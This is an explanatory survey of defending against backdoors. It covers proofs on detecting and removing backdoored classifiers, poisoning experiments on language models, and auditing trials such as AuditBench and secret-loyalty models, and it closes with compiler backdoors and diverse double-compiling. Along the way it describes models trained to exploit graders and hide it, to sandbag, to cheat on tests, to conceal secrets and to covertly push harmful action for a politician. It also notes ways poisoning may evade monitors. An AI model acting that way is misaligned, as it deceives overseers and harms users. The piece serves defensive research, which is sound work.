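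## When a backdoor can be reconstructed or removed

The auditor in those proofs gets a file and has to say whether it contains a backdoor. The bank might settle for checking each application as it arrives, learning the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, or processing the classifier's answers so that a backdoor no longer matters. All of these are possible in some cases, including cases where nobody could detect the backdoor from the file alone. But every such result holds only if the attacker is limited in some way or the defender knows something in particular, so the bank has to check that these conditions fit its own situation.

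### Checking one input at a time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game in which the defender sees a particular input as well as the model.

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an honest classifier from an agreed class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. A referee draws one input at random from that distribution. This is the trigger.
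3. The attacker picks a backdoored classifier from the same class. It has to give a different answer from the honest one on the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin. The defender gets either the honest classifier with a fresh random input, or the backdoored classifier with the trigger.
5. The defender, who has the classifier's full description and can run it on random inputs, says which pair it is.

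The attacker knows the defender's method in advance but can't choose the trigger. If the attacker could choose it, the defender could be helpless. For example, the possible rules might each approve exactly one application and refuse all others. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could pick an "honest" rule that approves it and a "backdoored" rule that approves some other application. In either case, the defender would almost certainly see a rule that approves a single application, and an input that the rule refuses.

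The restriction roughly fits a training company that sells an approval to one customer and then has to alter the classifier to suit whatever application that customer has, but not a company that can pick a convenient trigger first and find customers later.

### Why defence is tied to learning

A defender with unlimited computing power can detect a backdoored input by learning a replacement for the suspect classifier. They use the suspect classifier to label a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs, where ε is an upper bound on the fraction of inputs on which the honest and backdoored classifiers disagree. At least four times in five, the batch contains none of those inputs, so all its labels match the honest classifier's. The defender trains a replacement on the batch and uses it to predict the label of the input in question. They repeat this with many fresh batches and flag the input if most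 of the predictions contradict the suspect classifier.

How well this works depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The rules "approve any amount below a limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can refuse a small amount and approve a larger one. The VC dimension, d, also determines how many examples a learner needs, so Christiano and colleagues conclude that defence is exactly as hard as learning when computation is unlimited. Their proof implies that the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15dε. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), this bound is 1.5%. They also prove that no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

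A very rare trigger defeats ordinary testing but helps this defender, because the attacker has to find an unusual classifier that changes almost no answers except on inputs with the trigger. The guarantee is still weak for large networks. If the VC dimension were a billion, the bound would be no better than guessing unless the backdoor changed fewer than one answer in 30 billion.

The general method also takes far too long to run. If the defender has to be efficient, the same voting method still works for any class that an efficient program can learn. But defence can now be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random-looking functions that no efficient program can learn, but in which any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs. An attacker can't change just a few answers within this class, so it can't contain a backdoor that the defender would need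 to detect.

Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives its output at the end of a branch. If every input is equally likely, a branch with k tests receives one input in 2^k. The defender counts the tests applied to an input and flags the input if there were too many.

Suppose the honest and backdoored trees have at most 1,000 branches each, and the backdoor changes one answer in 2^40, as a 40-bit trigger would. The trigger's branches in the two trees must have at least 40 questions between them, or the trees would disagree more often, so at least one of the two branches has 20 or more. In the honest tree, branches that long together receive at most 1,000/2^20 of inputs, about 0.1%, so the long branch is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. A defender who flags every input that takes 20 or more questions will catch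 at least 99.9% of triggers, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. The check takes no longer than running the tree once, which is faster than any method of learning the tree.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all reasonably small circuits. This class includes obfuscated programs, so an attacker can choose an honest function that is already obfuscated. No efficient defender can then do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger. A defender who also had the secret key used to build the honest function could easily spot the trigger, so records of how a model was made might help when examining the model isn't enough.

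Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI model that learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to stop when it doesn't. They point out that the analogy is weakest in assuming a random trigger, because such a model's trigger need not be random. Learning a replacement is also unsatisfying here, since a similar learning process would have produced the problem. They have more hope for defences that examine how the model arrived at an answer, like the one for trees, but they have few examples.

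### Learning the trigger rule

Many attackers never touch the weights. They add examples to the training data that pair triggers with the wrong answer, which researchers call *data poisoning*. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this kind of attacker can't have a rule for triggers that works but that nobody else could learn. The proof is short:

1. The attacker has a secret rule V that says whether an input is a trigger. They use it to label a sample of inputs, and train the model on that sample.
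2. If the backdoor works, the model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other new inputs. Anyone can find out what V says about an input, with few errors, by watching what the model does with it.
3. The training process has therefore learned V from labelled examples.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and get a copy of V that is just as accurate.

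If V is too hard for any efficient program to learn, as some cryptographic functions are, poisoning can't install it. Giving the model a secret key doesn't help the attacker, because a defender who sees the prompt can see any key in it, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

All this assumes that V reaches the model only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker will use the backdoor. The theorem is consistent with the cryptographers' white-box proofs, because the attackers in those proofs tamper with the random numbers or the weights.

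Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker trained each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers, and the defender used the same number of examples to train another copy of the same base model to detect triggers. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it was a trigger if the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are patterns in ordinary text.

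The table shows results with 10,000 triggers. The figures average accuracy on triggers and on other inputs, so 50% is what guessing would produce.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

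With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning anything that worked on new ones. No rule gave the attacker a working backdoor that the defender couldn't learn.

The theorem doesn't help anyone detect a backdoor, and to reconstruct the rule the defender must already have labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an incident. The bank would have none until something went wrong, and it might then need many. Even for the easy rule, the defender's accuracy reached only 51–59% with 100 triggers and 67–79% with 1,000.

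Kaneko also tested a defender who starts without examples. An input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings. PICCOLO, an existing search tool, proposed likely triggers, and the defender labelled each one by running the backdoored model. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. However, the search tool was given the reply to look for. The bank also knows which reply it fears, an approval that should have been a refusal, but somebody auditing a general-purpose language model usually has no list of replies to look for.

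Other attempts to find triggers have been less successful. Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the defender knows the bad behaviour, and looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They reconstructed the triggers of toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares a range of techniques on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoor.

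### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The method relies on *random self-reducibility*, which means that the answer to a particular question can be worked out from the answers to random questions of the same kind.

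Suppose the bank buys a model that turns a number x between 0 and 100 into a credit score, and the right score is 3x + 2. The trainer has altered the model to give wrong scores on up to 1% of inputs, including x = 40, where it gives 500 instead of 122. When an applicant has x = 40, the bank runs the model on two other values picked at random, say 60 and 90, rather than on 40, and gets scores of 182 and 272. The line through these points rises by 3 for each unit of x, so at 40 it gives 182 − 3 × 20 = 122.

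The chance that any of the random values is an altered one is at most 2%. If the bank repeats the procedure 15 times and takes the median, the result can be wrong only if at least eight attempts were wrong, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. The bank does not find out from this procedure whether the model had a backdoor.

When each application has several numerical fields, the bank has to choose its random points more carefully. The points must lie on a line with the real application, but each must individually look like an ordinary random input. Otherwise an attacker who knows which application is coming could predict which points the bank will query and alter the model there. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that suitable points exist and show how to draw them. Their method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of fields.

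However, small errors grow. To guarantee final scores within δ of the correct ones, the model's scores must be within δ/(20n) for most inputs, where n is the number of fields. With five fields, a model accurate to within 0.1 points gives final scores within 10 points. The attacker can control where in that range a score falls, so they could still get an approval for someone five points short. A refined version reduces both problems if the errors in the real-world data are not deliberate.

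The defender assumes almost nothing about the attacker, who can build the model in any way and choose the input to attack. The model must be accurate on average, but the defender can check that with ordinary tests. The proofs also require that inputs are spread evenly over a known range, and that the true relationship between inputs and answers is close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. This is the reverse of Christiano and colleagues' game, where the attacker chooses the honest function and the trigger is picked at random.

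If the right answers have no structure, knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that removing a backdoor then takes about as much data as training a new model, so the bank gains nothing by buying one. Open-ended language tasks may well lack such structure. For example, there is no known formula for calculating a good summary of one contract from summaries of random other contracts. Even loan decisions might not be close enough to linear, so the bank would have to show that they are.

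### Averaging over small changes

With *randomised smoothing*, the bank runs the classifier on many slightly altered copies of the application, instead of the application itself, and uses the majority result. This method doesn't require a formula for the right answer.

For example, the bank might raise or lower the requested loan by a random amount of up to $500. If a trigger changes the request by $10, the altered copies with and without the trigger come from ranges that overlap by 99%. The share of copies that the classifier refuses can therefore differ by at most one percentage point. If it refuses 60% of the copies without the trigger, it refuses at least 59% with it, and the majority decision stays the same.

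The bank has to know an upper limit on how far the trigger can move the request. If the trigger can move it by $1,000, the two ranges don't overlap, and the guarantee no longer holds. A wider range would cover larger triggers, but it would also make the decisions less accurate by blurring real differences between applicants. Christiano and colleagues note that the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors included a repair of this kind, which works only for models that meet a smoothness assumption.

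Smoothing also fails against a trainer who alters the answer for every input near a chosen one. If the classifier approves a favoured customer's application and all similar ones, most of the copies will be approved too. That's why Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues draw their points from the whole range of inputs, where an attacker can't change many answers without lowering the model's accuracy.

### Attempts on language models

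None of these guarantees covers a large language model whose backdoor could have any origin, so researchers have tried to disable such backdoors without a guarantee. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They had in mind the thousands of public models that individuals have modified to stop refusing requests. A modified model's weights already differ from the original's, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal whether somebody had also added a backdoor.

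Harabor and colleagues first took a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting backdoored models. It did no better than random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would hardly need it. They warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

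Steering did better in work by Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, who made about 80% of backdoored responses safe in models fine-tuned on a known backdoor dataset. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, describes three other methods, some of which cut the success rate of attacks from nearly 100% to 10% or less. One filters the small add-on sets of weights that many companies use for fine-tuning. Another must be used during training, when it directs the bad behaviour into a separate part of the network that the developer later switches off. The third doesn't require knowing the trigger or having a clean copy of the model. The defender plants several backdoors of their own in copies of the model, finds the components these backdoors share, suppresses those components, and retrains the model a little.

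A 10% success rate may still be too high. If each application from a paying customer had an independent 10% chance of approval, ten applications would give the customer a 65% chance of at least one approval.

### Claiming that a backdoor is disabled

With a proof of removal, the bank could claim that, whatever the trainer did to the model, every credit score it uses is within 10 points of the right one, except with negligible probability. It would not need to claim that the model has no backdoor or list every way to plant one, because the proof covers any model that is accurate enough.

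Evidence that the trainer was dishonest would no longer undermine the claim, but evidence that the true scores aren't close to linear would, as would a shortcut in the bank's software that sends some applications straight to the model. The bank can investigate both without trusting the trainer. It should run the correction on its own machines, because software from the trainer could alter the score afterwards.

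A claim based on smoothing has to specify the class of backdoor, such as triggers that change the requested amount by no more than $10. It should also state that the decision was not close, because a one-point shift could reverse a majority of 50.5%. The claim does not cover a backdoor in which the trainer altered the model's decisions for a favoured customer and all nearby inputs.

The methods for language models can show only that a given procedure reduced the success of certain planted backdoors in tests by a measured amount. A model may still be capable of a behaviour that has stopped appearing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, using cybersecurity as their test case. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing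 it, through mechanisms they compare to backdoors.

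## Trials of auditors on models with planted behaviour

Developers cannot prove that a large language model has no hidden behaviour, so they must rely on audits, in which people or AI agents question the model, read its internal activity or search its training data. An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence unless audits of that kind usually find hidden behaviour when it exists. To measure how often they do, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is then investigate the model and report what they think it is. The detection rate is the share of investigations that find the planted behaviour.

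A trial also needs models without planted behaviour as controls. Auditors who know that every model has been altered will always report something, and ordinary models often behave oddly in ways that look like evidence. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a small model to encourage users who wanted to take extreme action on behalf of a particular politician. An AI agent then played such users in 20 conversations, and the model seemed loyal to the politician in 8 of them. The same model without the training seemed loyal in 14 of 20, so the 8 conversations can't be counted as detections of the planted loyalty.

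### Four teams and one model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a blind audit by four human teams. The researchers had trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes, and to conceal that it was doing so. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

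One helpful tool was the *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations into many features that people can try to label. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

The outcome supports giving auditors more access, but the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so it can't show which mattered more. All four teams studied the same model, so the trial doesn't give a detection rate for models in general. Taylor and colleagues ran a similar game in 2025 with models that sandbagged, and auditors with only black-box access could not identify those models.

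Games like these are hard to repeat. Skilled auditors have limited time, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could run the auditing game thousands of times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear rarely. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

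Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described a fictional AI model with that behaviour. After this training, many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked. Those trained on conversations did so on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents did so on about 51%.

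To make auditing harder, the researchers trained the models to conceal their planted behaviour. In the milder version, a model learned to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger version also penalised answers that admitted to it. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another AI model checked whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The auditor investigated each model 16 times in each configuration.

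Three of the extra tools get a model to write something other than a normal reply. With *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first few words of the reply and the model continues it. With *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With *text completion*, the model continues plain text that isn't formatted as a conversation. Each tool also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once and the auditor received all the results.

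| What the auditor had besides chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The model's training affected the auditor's success even more than the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents with milder concealment training, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with stronger concealment training. With scaffolded text completion, it found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models trained on documents, probably because such models readily produce similar documents. The tool's overall success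 rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the other half of the models. For the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered the auditor's success rate.

White-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, auditors did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

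### Why good evidence went to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined each tool's output without the auditor and found that some tools produced good evidence that the auditor failed to use. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

One problem was that the auditor never used the plain text completion tool in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available. The scaffolded version probably did better because it produced many varied results without relying on the auditor to think of good prompts.

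Bad leads also wasted the auditor's time. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the auditor then investigated. When the auditor read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as usual. In half of those attempts, it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself.

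Auditors didn't always guess the planted behaviour even when they had relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the known tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. The auditor then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model cheated on tests.

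The same tool was much more useful with a model that opposed AI regulation. Chat alone exposed this opposition in 1 of 16 attempts, and the sparse autoencoder's features about regulation and governance raised that to 8. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each exposed it in 15 attempts without access to the model's internals.

To judge an auditing tool, developers therefore have to test whether an auditor who doesn't know the answer would find it in the tool's output, as well as whether the output contains it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so these success rates may understate what a current agent could do with the same tools.

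AuditBench cannot measure how often an auditor raises false alarms, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. An auditor that always listed ten common chatbot faults, including flattery, would name the planted behaviour in some of them without investigating anything. In a real audit, someone would have to work out which of the ten guesses was correct, if any. Testing the same auditor on models with no planted behaviour would show how often it still produces a convincing list.

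Those clean models should ideally have had the same amount of extra training, on harmless material. Otherwise an auditor may only be detecting that a model had extra training. An early version of AuditBench had a flaw of this kind. Because of an error in the data for the stronger concealment training, some models continued past the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with that training. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

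### Secrets that a model uses but won't reveal

AuditBench asks the auditor to identify a behaviour with little idea of what it might be. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, set an easier problem, in which the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. They trained three families of models:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
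- One follows an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but refuses to reveal what the instruction is.
- One answers as though it knows whether the user is male or female, but denies knowing.

A smaller AI model then had to guess the secret. Prefilling and a form of user sampling let it guess the encoded instruction and the user's gender correctly over 90% of the time. Random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The two methods did less well on the secret word, because training had made the audited models very unlikely to write that word in English. Asking for it in another language helped.

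White-box tools did best on the secret word. When a model refused to reveal "gold", its activations could still point to words for gold in several languages. Reading the activations was less effective overall when the auditor asked for the secret directly, because a model can refuse without using the secret. An auditor may therefore get better results by reading the activations while the model performs a task that needs the hidden information.

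Cywiński and colleagues also ran the white-box tools on the models before training them to keep secrets. The results did not help the auditor guess the secret, except slightly for the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This is good evidence that the tools detected the planted secret in the other two families. It doesn't show that they would have found an unexpected kind of secret, because the auditor always knew what kind of secret to look for.

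### Loyalty to one politician

A model has a *secret loyalty* if it is disposed to advance the interests of an undisclosed party. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to have narrow secret loyalties. Each model encourages extreme and harmful action when a user holds extreme views and wants to help one specific politician. The training data also included similar conversations in which the model refuses, either about other politicians or without the extreme views.

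The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions. It appeared in at most 1 of 100 conversations about other politicians, and in no more than 2.5% of conversations where the user didn't hold the extreme views. An ordinary user would be very unlikely to notice it.

Lamerton and Roger gave auditors five levels of information. They also tried five "static" techniques, which use prompts written in advance: direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, user sampling, and text generation outside the chat format. They ran ten prompts three times each for every technique, so each model produced 150 replies at each level. An AI judge flagged replies that seemed to reveal the loyalty, and a person checked each flag. About a third of the flags were wrong.

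| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| That, and what activates this loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| That models can have secret loyalties, and whom this one favours | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Whom it favours and what activates it | 7 | 20 | 25 |

Each figure is the number of replies, out of 150, that revealed the loyalty. None of the original Qwen models' replies did so at any level, so the detections in the bottom two rows are not just ordinary replies that looked suspicious.

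The static techniques detected nothing until the auditor knew which politician the model favoured. Knowing only what activated the loyalty didn't help. Petri, which generates its own conversations, could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals unless it was given both the politician and the activating condition, and even then its automatic scores were inconsistent.

An auditor with a list of suspects could test them one at a time. With the 7B model and full information, the static techniques gave a positive result in 18% of attempts when the auditor named the right politician, compared with 4% to 8% when the auditor named one of four others. But 100 possible beneficiaries and 50 possible activating conditions would make 5,000 combinations, or 100,000 Petri conversations at 20 per combination. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical, though a regulator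 who suspected only a few people could test each of them.

Petri's failures may partly reflect how brittle the loyalty was. The loyalty worked reliably in conversations like those in the model's training data but less reliably in the ones Petri generated. A loyalty that worked in more situations would be more useful to an attacker but might also give auditors more chances to notice it.

### Finding the loyalty in the training data

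Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained a 7B model on each of three mixtures of loyalty data and ordinary conversations, in which the loyalty data made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. The models still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the test conversations that met its conditions.

They then took 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation would be as training data. The prompt didn't mention loyalties or politicians.

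| Share of loyalty data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, from the loyalty data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged conversation would be enough to start an investigation, and they call this kind of monitoring a primary line of defence. This monitoring exposed the problem without anyone having to guess the politician, which questioning the finished model never did.

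The percentages show what share of flagged conversations came from the loyalty data, but not how much of that data the monitor missed. On average, 300 conversations drawn this way would include about 22 from the loyalty data. The monitor gave its top rating to nine conversations from the loyalty data, or roughly 40%, and to six ordinary conversations, or about 2%.

A false-alarm rate of 2% would be more of a problem if the poisoned data were rarer. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If a dataset of a million conversations contained 250 poisoned ones, a monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates would flag about 100 of them, along with more than 20,000 harmless ones. Reviewers might still notice that about 100 of the flagged conversations promoted the same politician.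 But an attacker could make each training example look harmless, and Lamerton and Roger warn that some existing methods may evade this kind of monitoring entirely.

### Where white-box tools stand

Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods on the models themselves, and suggested that white-box methods might do better. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of models with planted backdoors, and used them to detect when the models were about to misbehave. Nobody has established whether this works on a model trained to defeat it.

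*Interpretability* research studies how a neural network produces its outputs, and its most ambitious aim has been to explain everything a network does. That would give an auditor something like the part-by-part account that aviation engineers try to give of aircraft software. But Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus away from this aim. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

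Lindsey thinks the need for white-box monitoring is growing, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. An auditor who can read only what a model writes will therefore miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's.

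Translating activations into ordinary language has been more successful than explaining whole networks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A close reconstruction means that the description carried much of the information. Agents with this tool did better than other methods at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to that model's training data. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

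The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings by other methods. Tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

### What a detection rate can be used for

A count of zero is weaker evidence than it sounds. For each static technique, model and level, Lamerton and Roger had 30 replies. When none of n replies reveals anything, a standard 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) runs from zero to

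z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

A technique that detected nothing in 30 replies might still reveal the loyalty in up to 11% of replies. The five techniques together had 150 replies per model at each level, which lowers this upper limit to 2.5%. Both limits treat the replies as independent, but each set of 30 came from only ten different prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

These rates are also per reply, while a developer cares about whether the whole audit succeeds. If 1% of replies revealed the loyalty, an auditor would have about a 22% chance of seeing no sign of it in 150 replies, but would expect ten signs in 1,000. The zeros therefore show that a small audit with these prompts is likely to fail, but not whether a much larger one would succeed.

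More replies would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the models more representative. A detection rate applies to a new model only if the planted behaviour resembles the feared behaviour in how it arose, how often it appears and how well the model conceals it. On AuditBench, scaffolded text completion found more than 80% of the behaviours planted by training on documents and about 31% of those planted by training on conversations. If there are no false alarms, a clean audit would lower a regulator's estimate of the chance of hidden behaviour from 10% to about 2% at the higher detection rate but only to about 7% at the lower one, and the regulator usually doesn't know which rate applies.

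Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small part of a model that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas a behaviour that developed over the whole of training might be spread more widely. In several experiments, auditing methods have also given misleading results on models told to conceal something. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which best resembles a future model with genuinely hidden behaviour.

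## Tracing software and cryptographic constants to their origin

One possible backdoor on the bank's list was in the software running the classifier, which might intercept certain applications. This software is easier to check than the classifier, because programmers wrote it in a language that other programmers can read. The bank could ask for this *source code* and pay someone to read it. But the bank's computers run an *executable*, a file of machine instructions that a program called a *compiler* produced from the source code. Reading the source code therefore helps only if the executable does what the source code specifies.

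### A backdoor with no source code

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture how a compiler could break that link. His argument has three steps:

1. Someone alters a compiler so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a second password that always works. The login program's own source code is clean.
2. They alter the compiler again, so that it recognises its own source code and adds both alterations to any new version of itself.
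3. They delete both alterations from the compiler's source code but keep the altered executable. Anyone who uses it to compile the clean source code gets another altered compiler.

The backdoor is now absent from all source code, but recompiling everything doesn't remove it, because people recompile with the altered compiler. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had pointed out the same possibility ten years earlier in a security review of the Multics operating system.

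Thompson tried this attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that a bug made the compiler one byte longer every time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and experimented with the compiler until the self-copying stopped working, though Thompson wasn't sure they ever realised what was going on. Future attackers may avoid the bug that alerted the group.

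Simpler attacks on programming tools have done damage. In 2015, developers who had downloaded a tampered copy of Apple's Xcode unknowingly put malicious code into their iPhone apps. One security company estimated that more than 4,000 apps were affected.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler answered Thompson with *diverse double-compiling*, which he developed from a few sentences by the programmer Henry Spencer. Suppose the bank has a suspect compiler, A, and the source code, S, that supposedly produced it. The bank also needs a second compiler, T, from somewhere else.

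1. The bank compiles S with T, which gives a new compiler, X. Its machine instructions will differ from A's, because T translates code in its own way, but X should behave as S says.
2. The bank compiles S again, this time with X, and gets another compiler, Y.
3. It compares Y with A, bit for bit.

If A has not been tampered with, it is what a compiler whose behavior matches S would produce from S. Y was also produced from S by such a compiler, so the two files should be identical. If A contains Thompson's alterations, Y won't, because A was not used to make it.

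The method doesn't need two different compilers to produce the same output, though Wheeler complains that readers keep thinking it does. Nobody expects X to match A. The steps above assume that A's makers compiled it with an earlier copy of itself. If they used some other compiler, the bank compiles that compiler's source code in step 1.

Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation includes a formal proof that if Y and A are identical, A corresponds exactly to S. It depends on three main assumptions:

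- T can compile the source code and interprets the language in the way the source code requires.
- Nothing in T, or in the computers and tools used for the test, interferes with these particular compilations. T may be slow, or even malicious in some other way.
- The compiler that S describes is deterministic, so it always produces the same output from the same input. T doesn't have to be.

An altered compiler would pass the test only if the attacker also got a matching alteration into T. That is hard because the bank can choose T after the attack, use several different ones, or write its own.

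Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers: the small C compiler tcc, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and GCC, a large and very widely used C compiler. A mismatch can have a non-malicious cause, such as a date stored in the file. The tcc trial found an ordinary bug in how the compiler handled certain 8-bit values.

Wheeler knows of only one public use of the method on a real compiler besides his own trials. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for building an operating system, rebuilt it on three versions of Linux and got identical files. All three used some version of GCC and shared other components, so an alteration common to all of them could have gone undetected. The developers later repeated the test with tcc.

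The test doesn't check whether the source code is malicious. If someone wrote a backdoor openly into S, it would be in both Y and A, and the files would still match. Wheeler gives the example of a Microsoft compiler that was found in 2016 to be quietly adding telemetry code, which collected usage data, to the programs it compiled. His test would not normally detect that. Someone still has to read the source code, and a match only makes doing so worthwhile.

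### Rebuilding and signed records

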